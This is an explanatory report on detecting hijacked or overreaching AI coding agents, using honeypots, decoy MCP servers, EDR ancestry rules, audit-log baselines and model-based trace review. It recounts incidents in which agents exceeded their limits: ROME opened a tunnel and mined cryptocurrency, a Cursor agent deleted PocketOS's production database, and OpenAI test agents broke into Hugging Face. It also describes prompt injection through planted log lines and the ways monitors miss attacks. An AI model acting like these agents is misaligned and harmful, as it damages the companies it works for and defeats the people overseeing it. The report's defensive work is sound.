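*Fingerprinting AI Attacks* (Ballmer, 2026) proposes four signals for recognising an attacker's agent: irregular timing at machine speed, a change of method after a failure, calls to model services, and a reaction to decoys. Ballmer writes for LimaCharlie, which sells security software, and presents no measurements, but other researchers' data can be used to test the proposals.

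Timing might help identify an agent, because a script runs at a regular pace and a person works slowly, while an agent works quickly but pauses for the model to choose the next step. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) measured response times on honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Most of the ordinary automated attacks on the honeypots were just as fast, so a quick reply could rule out a person but not a script.

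Agents can also be slow. In manual mode, the gaps between commands include the time the user takes to approve them. In Sophos's example, Codex made two attempts a second apart, and the published record then shows nothing for ten minutes. In Clark's first case, the attacker opened eight sessions in 113 seconds, an average of one every 16 seconds. A timing rule would have to cover both patterns, and the slower activity overlaps with what a skilled engineer can do.

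Changing method after a failure separates an agent from a simple script, but people do it as well. It is weak evidence of intent because malicious and benign agents both do it. The ransomware agent that Sysdig described went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. Codex switched from `certutil` to `bitsadmin` within three seconds while trying to install Python.

Calls to a model service help identify an agent on the machine where its harness runs. On Dana's laptop, a program that regularly contacts Anthropic and starts shells is probably Claude Code. But an intruder's harness can run on the intruder's own computer, where the victim can't monitor its calls to the model. In an attack like s1ngularity, the calls come from an agent the developer uses every day, so they would look normal.

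Decoys have the most evidence. Reworr and Volkov placed instructions for language models in their honeypots' login messages and command output, which an agent might obey but a script would ignore. Over about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of them possibly made by agents. In one of these eight sessions, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds, and the researchers suspected that a person had followed the instructions. The results date from January 2025 and don't measure how common such attacks are now.

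Newer models often resist planted instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found such instructions unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5, and warned that they can reveal to an attacker that the server is a decoy. But the agent in Clark's second case followed an instruction hidden in an error message. A reaction to a planted instruction is therefore useful evidence of an agent, but it proves little if nothing reacts.

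Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that don't depend on the agent obeying a planted instruction. One imitates an MCP server that offers credentials for deploying software. To get them, an agent must do three things:

1. It must name the model it uses. The decoy rejects names in the wrong format.
2. It must write a short record explaining each change. The decoy uses the text as a writing sample.
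3. It must wait while the decoy leaves a request unanswered. The time at which the connection closes can reveal the harness's time limit for commands.

The researchers define a request's discriminative power as the average total variation distance between the answers from different combinations of model and harness. This distance runs from 0, when two sets of answers have the same distribution, to 1, when they never overlap. For a yes-or-no result, it is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. If one harness closed a waiting connection within two minutes in 90% of runs and another in 10%, the distance would be 0.8.

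In 32% of runs, agents gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. Taking the first name at face value identified the model in 76% of runs. Ignoring placeholders and known false names raised this to 89%. When no usable name remained, the researchers compared short sequences of characters in the agent's writing with samples from known models. The combined method chose the right model from 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. In a separate test, the researchers identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

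These are strong results, but the researchers ran the attacks themselves and had writing samples from every candidate model. The method also identifies the software and not the user's purpose, so even a perfect identification would not distinguish GTG-1002 from Dana, since both use Claude Code. Contact with a decoy doesn't prove an attack either. Dana's agent might open a file of fake passwords while looking for the cause of the payment errors. Contact would be stronger evidence of an attack if the company had placed the decoy somewhere its agents' assigned work could not take them.

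### Comparing the task, the instruction and the destination

To tell a harmless agent from a hostile one, an investigator needs information about why the agent acted. The investigator can check whether the action was part of the assigned task, where the instruction came from, and where the data went. The table applies these three checks to the four versions of the payment command.

| Version | Does the command fit the task? | Where did the instruction come from? | Where did the password go? |
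|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised debugging | Yes. Dana asked for the cause of the errors and expected the agent to enter the pod | Dana's request | The company that hosts the model |
| Overreach | No. Dana had limited the agent to the logs | Dana's request, but the model chose a forbidden step | The company that hosts the model |
| Hijacking | Printing the variables may fit, but sending them elsewhere does not | Text that an attacker had planted in a log line | The model's host, then an address chosen by the attacker |
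| Intrusion | Nobody at the company assigned a task | The attacker | The attacker's computer |

To compare the agent's actions with its task, the investigator must find the developer's request in the exported events or the session file. Even then, it can be unclear whether the actions were within the task. "Find out why" does not specify whether the agent may print environment variables, so the investigator also needs the company's rules and Dana's account of what she expected.

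A stated task can also be false. GTG-1002 told Claude that the work was defensive testing, and each request fitted that description. A company should therefore compare the agent's actions with a task it can confirm independently, such as an incident ticket assigned to Dana. A description in the prompt is weaker evidence, because an intruder who controls the session could have written it.

The origin of an instruction is harder to establish, because a tool call doesn't record which text led the model to make it. If the agent sent the password to an unfamiliar address, the investigator can search the session for where that address first appeared. If it first appeared in a log line, that is strong evidence of hijacking. If it doesn't appear before the tool call, the model may have generated it itself, or the session record may be incomplete.

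Network records can show the destination, but a well-known destination isn't necessarily safe. Codex's download from python.org was reassuring because that site is the official source of the program. The tunnel providers in Elastic's case were equally well known, but their names did not show who would use the tunnel. In Clark's first case, the attacker sent requests through Cloudflare, a large internet services company, and 12 calls to the cloud provider came from 11 different addresses within 22 seconds. An investigator has to identify who controls the account or machine behind the service.

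Even in authorised debugging, the password also goes to the model's host. Whether the host is allowed to receive it depends on the company's agreement with the provider and its own rules about secrets. The team may decide to replace the password even if it finds no attacker and no disobedience by the agent.

### The firewall alerts on Alibaba's training servers

An incident at the Chinese technology company Alibaba shows how these comparisons can change an investigation. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers trained ROME, a model for software work and other multi-step tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that earns rewards is strengthened. During training, ROME acted as an agent that could call tools and run code in an isolated environment.

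Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected misconfigured network controls or an outside break-in. The violations then recurred at irregular intervals during several training runs.

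The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their system records and the logs of the training runs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code, and the model's logs contained the calls that had led to the traffic. In one episode, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address. The researchers also found that the agent had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

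The tunnel and the mining were clearly outside the agent's tasks, since no prompt asked for them and the tasks didn't require them. It is less certain why the agent did this. The researchers attribute the behaviour to the agent's use of tools under reinforcement learning. But they drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories for the training tasks, and such repositories can contain planted instructions. Their account of the incident doesn't mention a search for any in the material the agent had read.

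The researchers do not say who controlled the outside address, which raises the same doubt. If an attacker controlled it, hijacking or intrusion would be much more likely. The published evidence best supports overreach, but it does not include the logs or the number of episodes. The researchers' conclusion that the agent made the calls is better supported, and it depended on the tool-call records. With only the firewall's alerts, the team might have kept looking for an intruder.

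## Deciding which actions should raise an alert

To check an agent's action against its task, an analyst may need the session record, the network logs and a conversation with the developer. No team can do this for every session, so teams have to choose which actions raise an alert. The choice is difficult because misbehaviour is probably rare, so even a detector that seldom makes a mistake can produce many more false alerts than real ones.

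### The arithmetic of rare events

The share of alerts that are real depends on the proportion of sessions in which the agent misbehaves (*p*), the share of those sessions that the detector flags (the detection rate, *d*), and the false positive rate (*f*).

share of alerts that are real = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month, agents misbehave in 10 of them, and the detector catches 9 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector also flags about 1,000 harmless sessions, so 9 of 1,009 alerts (0.9%) are real. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert would need 168 hours a month to review them all. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detector flags about 10 harmless sessions, so 9 of 19 alerts (47%) are real and the review takes about three hours.

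Catching more of the misbehaviour barely reduces the share of false alerts. If a detector caught all 10 cases at a false positive rate of 1%, 99% of its alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

A long run of harmless cases may also make people worse at noticing a harmful one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an approval prompt. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An analyst with 1,000 false alerts in the queue is in a similar position, although the testers were approving commands rather than investigating alerts, and Anthropic was arguing for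 its automatic alternative to the prompts.

Published false positive rates are comparable only if they use the same unit, such as commands or sessions. A rate per command looks much lower than a rate per session, because a session contains many commands. If a detector wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless commands, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in a session of 100 harmless commands is 1 − 0.996^100, or 33%.

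### Actions that are risky whoever performs them

The simplest rules match a risky action regardless of who performed it. For the payment command, the team could search the audit log for exec requests in the `payments` namespace that run `env` or `printenv`. This rule would match whether Dana, her agent or an intruder with her login made the request. It would probably raise far fewer alerts than Elastic's rule, which matches every exec, because engineers have many other reasons to enter a pod.

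The number of false alerts depends on how often engineers print a production container's variables for good reasons. A company can reduce that number by changing how people work. For example, if it moved the database password out of the environment variables and gave engineers another way to check the service's settings, almost nobody would need the command, and an alert on it would be more likely to indicate misbehavior.

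In Narasimha's example, agents run the code they write in sandboxes that contain no service account token. A Tetragon policy kills any process that tries to open a file in the folders where Kubernetes and Amazon normally place these tokens. A match is almost certainly worth investigating, because a legitimate program in the sandbox has no reason to look for a token there. In the payment pod, where the application may use its token to call the API server, the same rule could kill the application itself.

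Teams already have many rules of this kind. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that existing detections for data theft, privilege escalation and reverse shells (remote shells that connect out to an attacker) work on agents unchanged. For example, a hijacked agent that opened a reverse shell from the payment pod could trigger a rule written years before coding agents existed.

Fixed rules are less useful against overreach, where the action may be dangerous only because the user forbade it. For example, a fixed rule doesn't account for Dana limiting the agent to the logs. Narasimha acknowledges a similar limit, that a policy can forbid arguments known to be harmful but can't be used to judge whether a permitted action is wise.

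### Rules that look for an agent among a process's ancestors

A rule can also treat an action differently because an agent started it. Elastic (2026) published one in February, named *Elastic Defend Alert from GenAI Utility or Descendant*. Elastic Defend is the company's EDR product. The rule detects nothing new itself. It searches for alerts that Elastic Defend has already raised and picks out those that occurred under an agent:

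1. The query collects Elastic Defend's alerts, along with records of processes whose parent has a name on a list of AI tools, such as `claude`, `codex` or `cursor`. It also accepts the Node interpreter as a parent if the command line mentions OpenClaw, another AI agent, or one of two related names.
2. It notes the identifier of each of these parent processes.
3. It keeps the alerts whose process ancestry contains one of those identifiers. The rule's description mentions only the process and its direct parent, but the query accepts any recorded ancestor.
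4. It discards alerts from four named rules, three of which already refer to AI tools in their titles.

In the February version, a single remaining alert was enough. Elastic rated the result critical, with a risk score of 99, compared with 47 for its general exec rule.

That rating is hard to reconcile with evidence that such alerts are often harmless. Intezer classified about 94% of its AI-related alerts as noise, and Codex triggered a series of blocks at a Sophos customer while downloading Python. If a team treated every EDR alert on an agent's activity as critical, most of its urgent investigations would be into software installations and similar work.

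Elastic has since narrowed the rule. The version that Elastic (2026) updated on 25 November requires at least two different detections under the same agent process and discards alerts from nine rules instead of four. The rule is still rated critical, with a score of 99, but is now labeled "Noise: Medium". Elastic doesn't publish how many alerts either version raised or what share of them were real.

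Requiring two detections helps less than it might seem, because an agent that changes method after a block can match a second rule. If Elastic Defend had rules equivalent to Sophos's, Codex's harmless Python download would produce a critical alert. The "critical" label reasonably describes the harm a hijacked agent could do, but it doesn't measure the probability that the agent has been hijacked.

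The new version could also miss an attack that triggers only one detection. The query runs every five minutes and reads the last nine minutes of records, so it wouldn't combine two detections an hour apart. In both cases, the original Elastic Defend alerts would still exist with their own severity. The rule is therefore better for prioritizing alerts than for deciding which ones an analyst may ignore.

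Elastic's rule probably wouldn't fire on the payment command. The rule starts from an EDR alert, and running `kubectl` on a developer's laptop is unlikely to trigger one. The shell in the pod wouldn't match either, because it descends from the container runtime.

The team could write its own ancestry rule for `kubectl exec` under an agent. The laptop's record might not show which cluster the command reached, because `kubectl` takes the cluster from its configuration file unless the command names one. To avoid alerts about test clusters, the rule would have to match the laptop record to a production exec request in the audit log. At a company that bars agents from production pods, this rule would detect the overreach and hijacking versions of the payment command, but it would miss an intruder using Dana's login from another computer. If the company allowed agents into those pods, the rule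 would also flag every authorised debugging session they ran.

Sysdig's agent rules raise alerts directly instead of reordering existing ones. Carter (2026), in *Runtime security for AI coding agents*, announced them as an addition to the company's general detections. They cover four kinds of behaviour, which differ in how much an alert means:

- **Installing an agent.** Hernández and Lo Prete call this rule informational. On a developer's laptop, it helps the company keep a list of agents. On a node that runs the payment service, where nobody should install one, it could justify an immediate investigation.
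- **Opening an agent's configuration folder from an unrelated program.** The folder contains login tokens and session data, so this rule is aimed at theft from the agent. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* covers a related danger on macOS and Windows, where changes to the configuration can make an agent run an attacker's commands the next time it starts.
- **Reading sensitive files.** Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* has a similar purpose and a high severity rating. Its documentation notes that on Linux it sees only the creation of files, not reads, so the two products may report different things about the same action. Neither rule would help with the payment command, because the password was in an environment variable.
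- **Starting an agent with a permission-bypass flag.** The alert comes before the agent has done anything, which gives the team time to intervene.

Hernández and Lo Prete describe all four as high-confidence indicators and say that Sysdig tuned them on production workloads. They publish no alert counts or false positive rates, and the rules are part of a product that Sysdig sells.

The rule for bypass flags would probably be very noisy on developers' laptops. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. At that rate, the illustrative company with 100,000 sessions a month would have 25,000 that started in bypass mode. Some developers may turn the mode on in a settings file, and a rule that reads the command line would miss those sessions. The rule would be more useful on machines that hold production credentials, or at a company that forbids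 the flag and enforces the ban.

Every ancestry rule depends on recognising the agent. Elastic's list includes `gemini-cli`, but Gemini CLI runs inside Node, and the query accepts Node only for OpenClaw and the related names, so it may not match Gemini CLI. A team can check by starting each agent its developers use and having it perform a harmless action that should trigger the rule.

### What each identity normally does

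A team can detect unusual behavior by comparing an identity's actions with a baseline, a record of what it usually does. Narasimha proposes building a baseline for each agent identity from the Kubernetes audit log and alerting on new verbs, new namespaces and unusual request rates. This works only if each agent has its own login.

Suppose that `payments-debugger`, the agent service account from the earlier example, has a month of history. The values in the table are invented.

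| Feature | History of `payments-debugger` | The payment command |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | `get` and `list` on pods, `get` on their logs | `get` on `pods/exec`, which is new |
| Namespace | `payments` | `payments`, so nothing new |
| Request rate | Up to 60 a minute during a task | One request, so nothing unusual |
| Refused requests | No more than one per task | One if the role excludes exec, otherwise none |

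Only the operation is unusual, and the baseline must include the subresource to show that. An exec request over WebSockets has the verb `get`, which this agent uses all the time, so a baseline of verbs alone would miss the payment command.

A new operation, such as entering a pod, is a strong signal when it comes from an agent that only reads the payment service's logs. The company knows the agent has no reason to enter a pod, so either someone changed the agent's job, the agent overreached, or an attacker is involved. Any of these is worth a few minutes of an analyst's time.

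Dana's laptop agent has a much weaker baseline. On Monday it fixes a test, on Tuesday it investigates the cluster's name lookup service, and on Wednesday it enters a payment pod. Each task brings new commands and perhaps a new namespace, so alerting on everything new would produce an alert for almost every task. If the team waits until the history covers all of Dana's work, the baseline will contain nearly everything her login can do, and the payment command will look normal. The history also includes her own manual work, which widens the baseline further. Hernández and Lo Prete call behavioural profiling of agents promising but "still an ongoing challenge".

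A baseline can also include the behaviour it should detect. If an agent was already overreaching during the month used to build the baseline, its later overreach will match the baseline. Someone who knows the agent's job should therefore review the first baseline before the team relies on it.

Alerts based on request rate are better suited to catching runaway behaviour than single commands. Narasimha describes an agent that repeatedly restarts an application when the problem is a failing database. No attacker is present and each restart may be permitted, but the audit log shows the burst of requests. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of its own agents from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods. If an agent did this with one exec request per pod, a rate rule could raise an alert after the first few dozen requests. Agents also work in bursts during ordinary tasks, so the team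 should compare a task's request rate with the rates of earlier tasks, not with the agent's hourly average, which includes long idle periods.

Narasimha considers a spike in refused calls a strong signal of an injection attempt in progress. A few refusals are weaker evidence. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code's auto mode. An alert on every refusal would flag thousands of sessions at the illustrative company. Auto mode instead stops the agent and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A team could start with similar thresholds for refused Kubernetes requests and adjust them based on its own records. Narasimha's paper reports no measurements for any of these signals.

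### Asking a language model to review the trace

A language model can compare the agent's actions with its task, which fixed rules and baselines can't do well. It reads the trace, a record of the agent's instructions, tool calls and results, and judges whether an action is harmful. If Dana had told the agent to look only at the logs, that instruction would be in the trace, and the model could recognise the payment command as overreach. An intruder who ran `kubectl` directly would leave no agent trace.

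Reviewing every action is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a cheaper design in which a set of rules, called the gate, selects actions for a model to examine. Some rules match a single action, such as a particular kind of shell command, while others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context followed by an outbound transfer. In the payment example, a single-action rule could select `kubectl exec`, and a sequence rule could select any attempt to send data out after the agent had printed the variables.

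The reviewing model receives the selected action before it runs, along with the task, recent records and a description of the rule that matched. It returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags a run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

A second use of a model improves the gate. Zhang and colleagues started with one broad rule, which selected every action that could change something or send information out, and a general set of instructions for the reviewer. An optimising model then examined missed harmful runs and wrongly flagged harmless ones, and proposed new rules and instructions. The researchers kept a proposal only if it raised this score:

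*J* = TPR − FPR − λ × *C* / *C*₀

TPR is the detection rate, FPR is the false positive rate, *C* is the average number of tokens (units of text that a model processes) used to review a run, and *C*₀ is that average for the starting version. λ is the weight given to token use, which the researchers set to 0.1. After five rounds, the detection rate on the tuning runs was 95.0%, the false positive rate was 7.5%, and the average review used 15,700 tokens, down from 34,300. The score was 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3, or 0.829, compared with 0.325 at the start.

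Zhang and colleagues used recorded runs of older models, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, on OpenAgentSafety, a public collection of simulated workplace tasks. The agents had a shell, files, a browser and a chat with simulated colleagues, some of whom pressed the agents to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 303 runs that an automatic check and a model judge gave the same label, safe or unsafe. They tested the finished system on 149 of these, 81 unsafe and 68 safe, from tasks that had not been used to tune it.

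| Configuration | Detection rate | False positive rate | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and halved the false positive rate, but missed more unsafe runs. The reviewer's better instructions probably matter as much as the gate, because before tuning the reviewer examined most actions but caught only 37.0% of the unsafe runs.

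On this test set, 59 of the 63 runs that the tuned system flagged were unsafe, or 94%. The share is this high because more than half of the test runs were unsafe. At the illustrative company, where only 10 in 100,000 sessions are unsafe, the same rates would give about 7 real alerts and 5,900 false ones, so only 0.12% of alerts would be real. Reviewing every action would catch 8 of the 10 unsafe sessions but produce about 11,800 false alerts.

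The score *J* doesn't account for this imbalance, because it gives equal weight to a one-point rise in detection and a one-point rise in false positives. At the illustrative company, a one-point rise in detection finds an extra 0.1 misbehaving sessions a month, while the same rise in false positives adds about 1,000 false alerts. A team tuning a system for production would have to give false positives far more weight than *J* does.

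The rates are uncertain. The 5.9% false-alarm rate comes from 4 of 68 safe runs, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set, the same system wrongly flagged 24.2% of safe runs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to harmless runs that repeatedly drew suspicious verdicts. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety controls refused some review requests, mostly for harmful runs. The researchers made the unusual decision to count each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections rest on refusals alone. If refusals didn't count as detections, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%. Removing runs with disputed labels probably also made the test easier than real use, where a security team has to judge those cases too.

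Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on groups of cooperating agents, one to obtain a secret key and the other to destroy a data store. The system caught all 20 attack runs and flagged none of the 20 harmless ones. However, the reviewer had almost nothing to examine in the harmless runs, and zero false positives in 20 runs is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 14%. The researchers suggest adding legitimate sensitive operations, such as authorised debugging in a payment pod, to later tests.

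Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar two-stage design. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the fast check alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

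The 0.4% is a rate per tool call, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5.9% per run that Zhang and colleagues measured. When their model examined every action, it made an average of eight reviews per run. Over eight calls, a 0.4% error rate would amount to about 3% per run if the errors were independent. At these rates, both systems would raise more objections than an analyst could investigate.

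Anthropic avoids this by returning most objections to the agent, which can try something else. A false positive then leads to a retry instead of an investigation. The same approach would suit the payment command. The reviewer could block it and have the agent ask Dana, and the security team would get an alert only if the agent kept trying. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. It is similarly hard to tell whether "Find out why" gave the agent permission to enter the pod, since either reading is reasonable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

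A model that reviews logs may read text written by an attacker. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore recommends using checks that need no model wherever possible. Anthropic withholds tool output from its classifier for the same reason.

OpenAI's experience suggests that model review can run at a large scale while sending people few alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says it monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, people received alerts for no more than about one in 20,000 trajectories. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported separately. This is some evidence of good detection,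 but employees can report only what they notice, and the figures come from OpenAI itself.

In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter who appears to work on the system writes that different monitors check every trajectory several times. If two monitors each had a false positive rate of 1% and made independent errors, requiring both to object would reduce the rate to 0.01%. If each caught 90% of the misbehaviour, requiring both would also reduce the share caught to 81%. But two models are likely to object to some of the same harmless actions, so the false positive rate would fall by less.

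### Tuning a rule without hiding an attack

When a rule produces too many false alerts, the usual remedy is to add an exception. For agents, a tempting exception is to ignore everything that a trusted agent starts. The publisher's digital signature seems to support this, because it confirms that the program is the genuine Claude Code or Codex. Such an exception might have removed most of the false alerts at Intezer's customers.

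Ignoring everything under `claude` would also hide hijacking. A hijacked agent is the same signed program, started by the same developer. Only the text in its prompt has changed, and the signature doesn't cover that text. In the payment example, both Dana's request and the attacker's planted log line would lead to `claude` starting a shell and the shell starting `kubectl`. A team that ignored these processes would get no alert when the agent sent the password to the attacker's server.

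Developers who write permission exceptions for convenience often make them broad. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets Claude Code run some shell commands without asking. Five per cent of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a general interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. Auto mode ignores these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

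Elastic's guide to its ancestry rule suggests excluding known-safe rule names or command-line patterns, or limiting the rule to more severe alerts. Excluding a rule name is simple but affects every agent on every machine. A narrower exception describes one harmless action. Suppose that `payments-debugger` has permission to check disk space in the payment pod and triggers the general exec rule each time. An exception might look like this, in an invented format:

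```yaml
rule: exec into a production pod
user: system:serviceaccount:agents:payments-debugger
namespace: payments
pod: payments-api
command: ["df", "-h"]
reason: routine disk-space check
owner: payments team
expires: 2027-01-31
```

All of the conditions must match, including the whole command. An exception for any command that begins with `sh -c` would also cover `sh -c env` and anything else passed to the shell. When the exception expires, someone has to decide whether the agent still needs it. The action should also be harmless if an attacker causes it. An attacker who hijacked this agent could make it run `df -h` without an alert, but would learn only how full the disks were.

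The exception should silence the alert but leave the event in the log. If an investigator later finds that the agent was hijacked, the disk checks may help show when it was active. An exception this narrow works only if the agent has its own login.

A rule can look better than it is because the team tunes it to handle the cases already in its records. Zhang and colleagues' system caught 95.0% of the unsafe runs used for tuning but 72.8% of those in the test. A team should therefore keep some past sessions out of the tuning and check the rule against them.

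When misbehaviour is this rare, reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions won't reveal much about what the alerts miss. At the illustrative company, a sample of 1,000 sessions would contain an average of 0.1 with misbehaviour. The team can learn more by staging the behaviour it wants to catch. For example, it could put a fake password in a test pod, have an agent print it and send it to a server the company controls, and confirm that each step raises an alert. Repeating the test after adding each new exception would show whether the exception had silenced more alerts than the team intended.

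## How quickly past incidents were noticed

Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and someone recognising it as harmful. Several incidents from 2026 have enough published dates to estimate it. The shortest delay was less than about a day, after a deletion that took a company's service offline. The longest was at least 12 weeks, for break-ins that the company running the agents discovered only when it searched its old records.

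These cases probably understate the usual delay, because they include only incidents that someone eventually noticed. In two of the main cases, the models were taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, so those cases aren't evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent breaks into another company.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume,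 so one request deleted both. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

The outage lasted 30 hours. Railway took two days to recover the data, and PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until then. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says the agent deleted all the backups, but the agent evidently did not delete the three-month-old one.

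Crane described the deletion in public the following day, so it was noticed within about a day. The service's failure probably alerted someone much sooner, but Computing doesn't report when. Crane then asked the agent what had happened. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, this is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Railway's record of the request and the agent's session would be better evidence of what it did.

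An alert after the deletion could only have started the recovery sooner. The table lists the steps at which a warning might have come.

| Step | Possible warning | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential problem in staging | An alert on failed logins | Probably not, because such faults are routine |
| The agent finds a working token in the project's files | An alert on reading credentials | Only if the rule recognised the file and someone responded before the deletion |
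| The agent prepares the deletion request | A hook that asks the user before any deletion | Yes, if the hook recognised the request, because it runs first |
| Railway receives the request | A demand for confirmation | Yes, but Railway's system did not ask for any |
| The database disappears | An alert that the service is down | Too late to prevent the loss |

The second step was the first unusual one, but it would have been hard to detect. An agent reads many project files in an ordinary task, and a token inside one of them doesn't make the file look like a password store. It is unclear whether Crane's nine seconds include the search for the token. If the agent found the token several minutes before the deletion, a person might have had time to intervene.

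A rule that searches the logs every five minutes would almost certainly have been too slow. If the deletion began at a random moment, the chance that a search would start within the next nine seconds is 9/300, or 3%, and an analyst would still have had to read the alert. A rule that looked for the word "production" in the agent's commands might not have matched, because by the agent's own account, it had identified the volume by an ID and believed the volume belonged to staging.

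Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. He asked for stricter confirmations and for tokens that customers can limit to particular operations. Both safeguards would apply before the deletion, when a warning could still prevent it.

### Two days inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet from their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, gained administrator-level access to several Kubernetes clusters, and copied private source code and test data. The intrusion into Hugging Face was also a case of overreach by OpenAI's agents, because nobody had told them to attack another company.

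*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face published later that month. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days. The pace varied widely, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

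| Date in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network and source code systems |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

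For Hugging Face, detection delay starts at 04:38 UTC on the Saturday, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first obtained data from its production systems. The data came from a production pod's environment variables and included credentials, the same kind of data that Dana's agent printed in the payment example. The agents obtained it through a flaw in how the service processed datasets, not through `kubectl exec`, so an alert rule for exec requests would not have matched. They first ran a command of their own on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters.

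Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, according to Dubach. If it also detected them that Monday, detection took between 43 and 58 hours. By then, the agents had held administrator-level access for at least 19 hours.

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to separate possible attacks from everyday noise in security records. In its disclosure, the company writes that it detected the compromise by correlating several signals, but it doesn't identify them or say when the first one appeared. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that an earlier signal may have gone unanswered over the weekend, although the company doesn't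 say so.

Could people have reviewed the agents' actions as they happened? Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) calculates how long it would take at 30 seconds an action:

17,600 × 30 seconds = 528,000 seconds, or about 147 hours

Reviewing one action from each cluster would have taken more than 52 hours. One person reviewing every action without sleeping would have fallen behind during the 108-hour campaign. Saturday's actions alone would have required 64 hours of review, or eight people working eight-hour shifts.

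Docker assumed the 30 seconds, and it sells sandboxes as an alternative to approving each action. The estimate also leaves out the harmless activity a reviewer would have had to read, so the real task would have been larger. But one clearly suspicious action would have been enough to start an investigation, so the calculation is a better argument against approving every action than against having people investigate selected alerts.

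### Rebuilding the attack from logs

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack in detail partly because it obtained some of the agents' logs. The agents had worked from a machine outside both companies, and Hugging Face's responders retrieved the logs from it while stopping the intrusion. They matched the commands in these logs to records from Hugging Face's processing nodes, its API and the affected pod.

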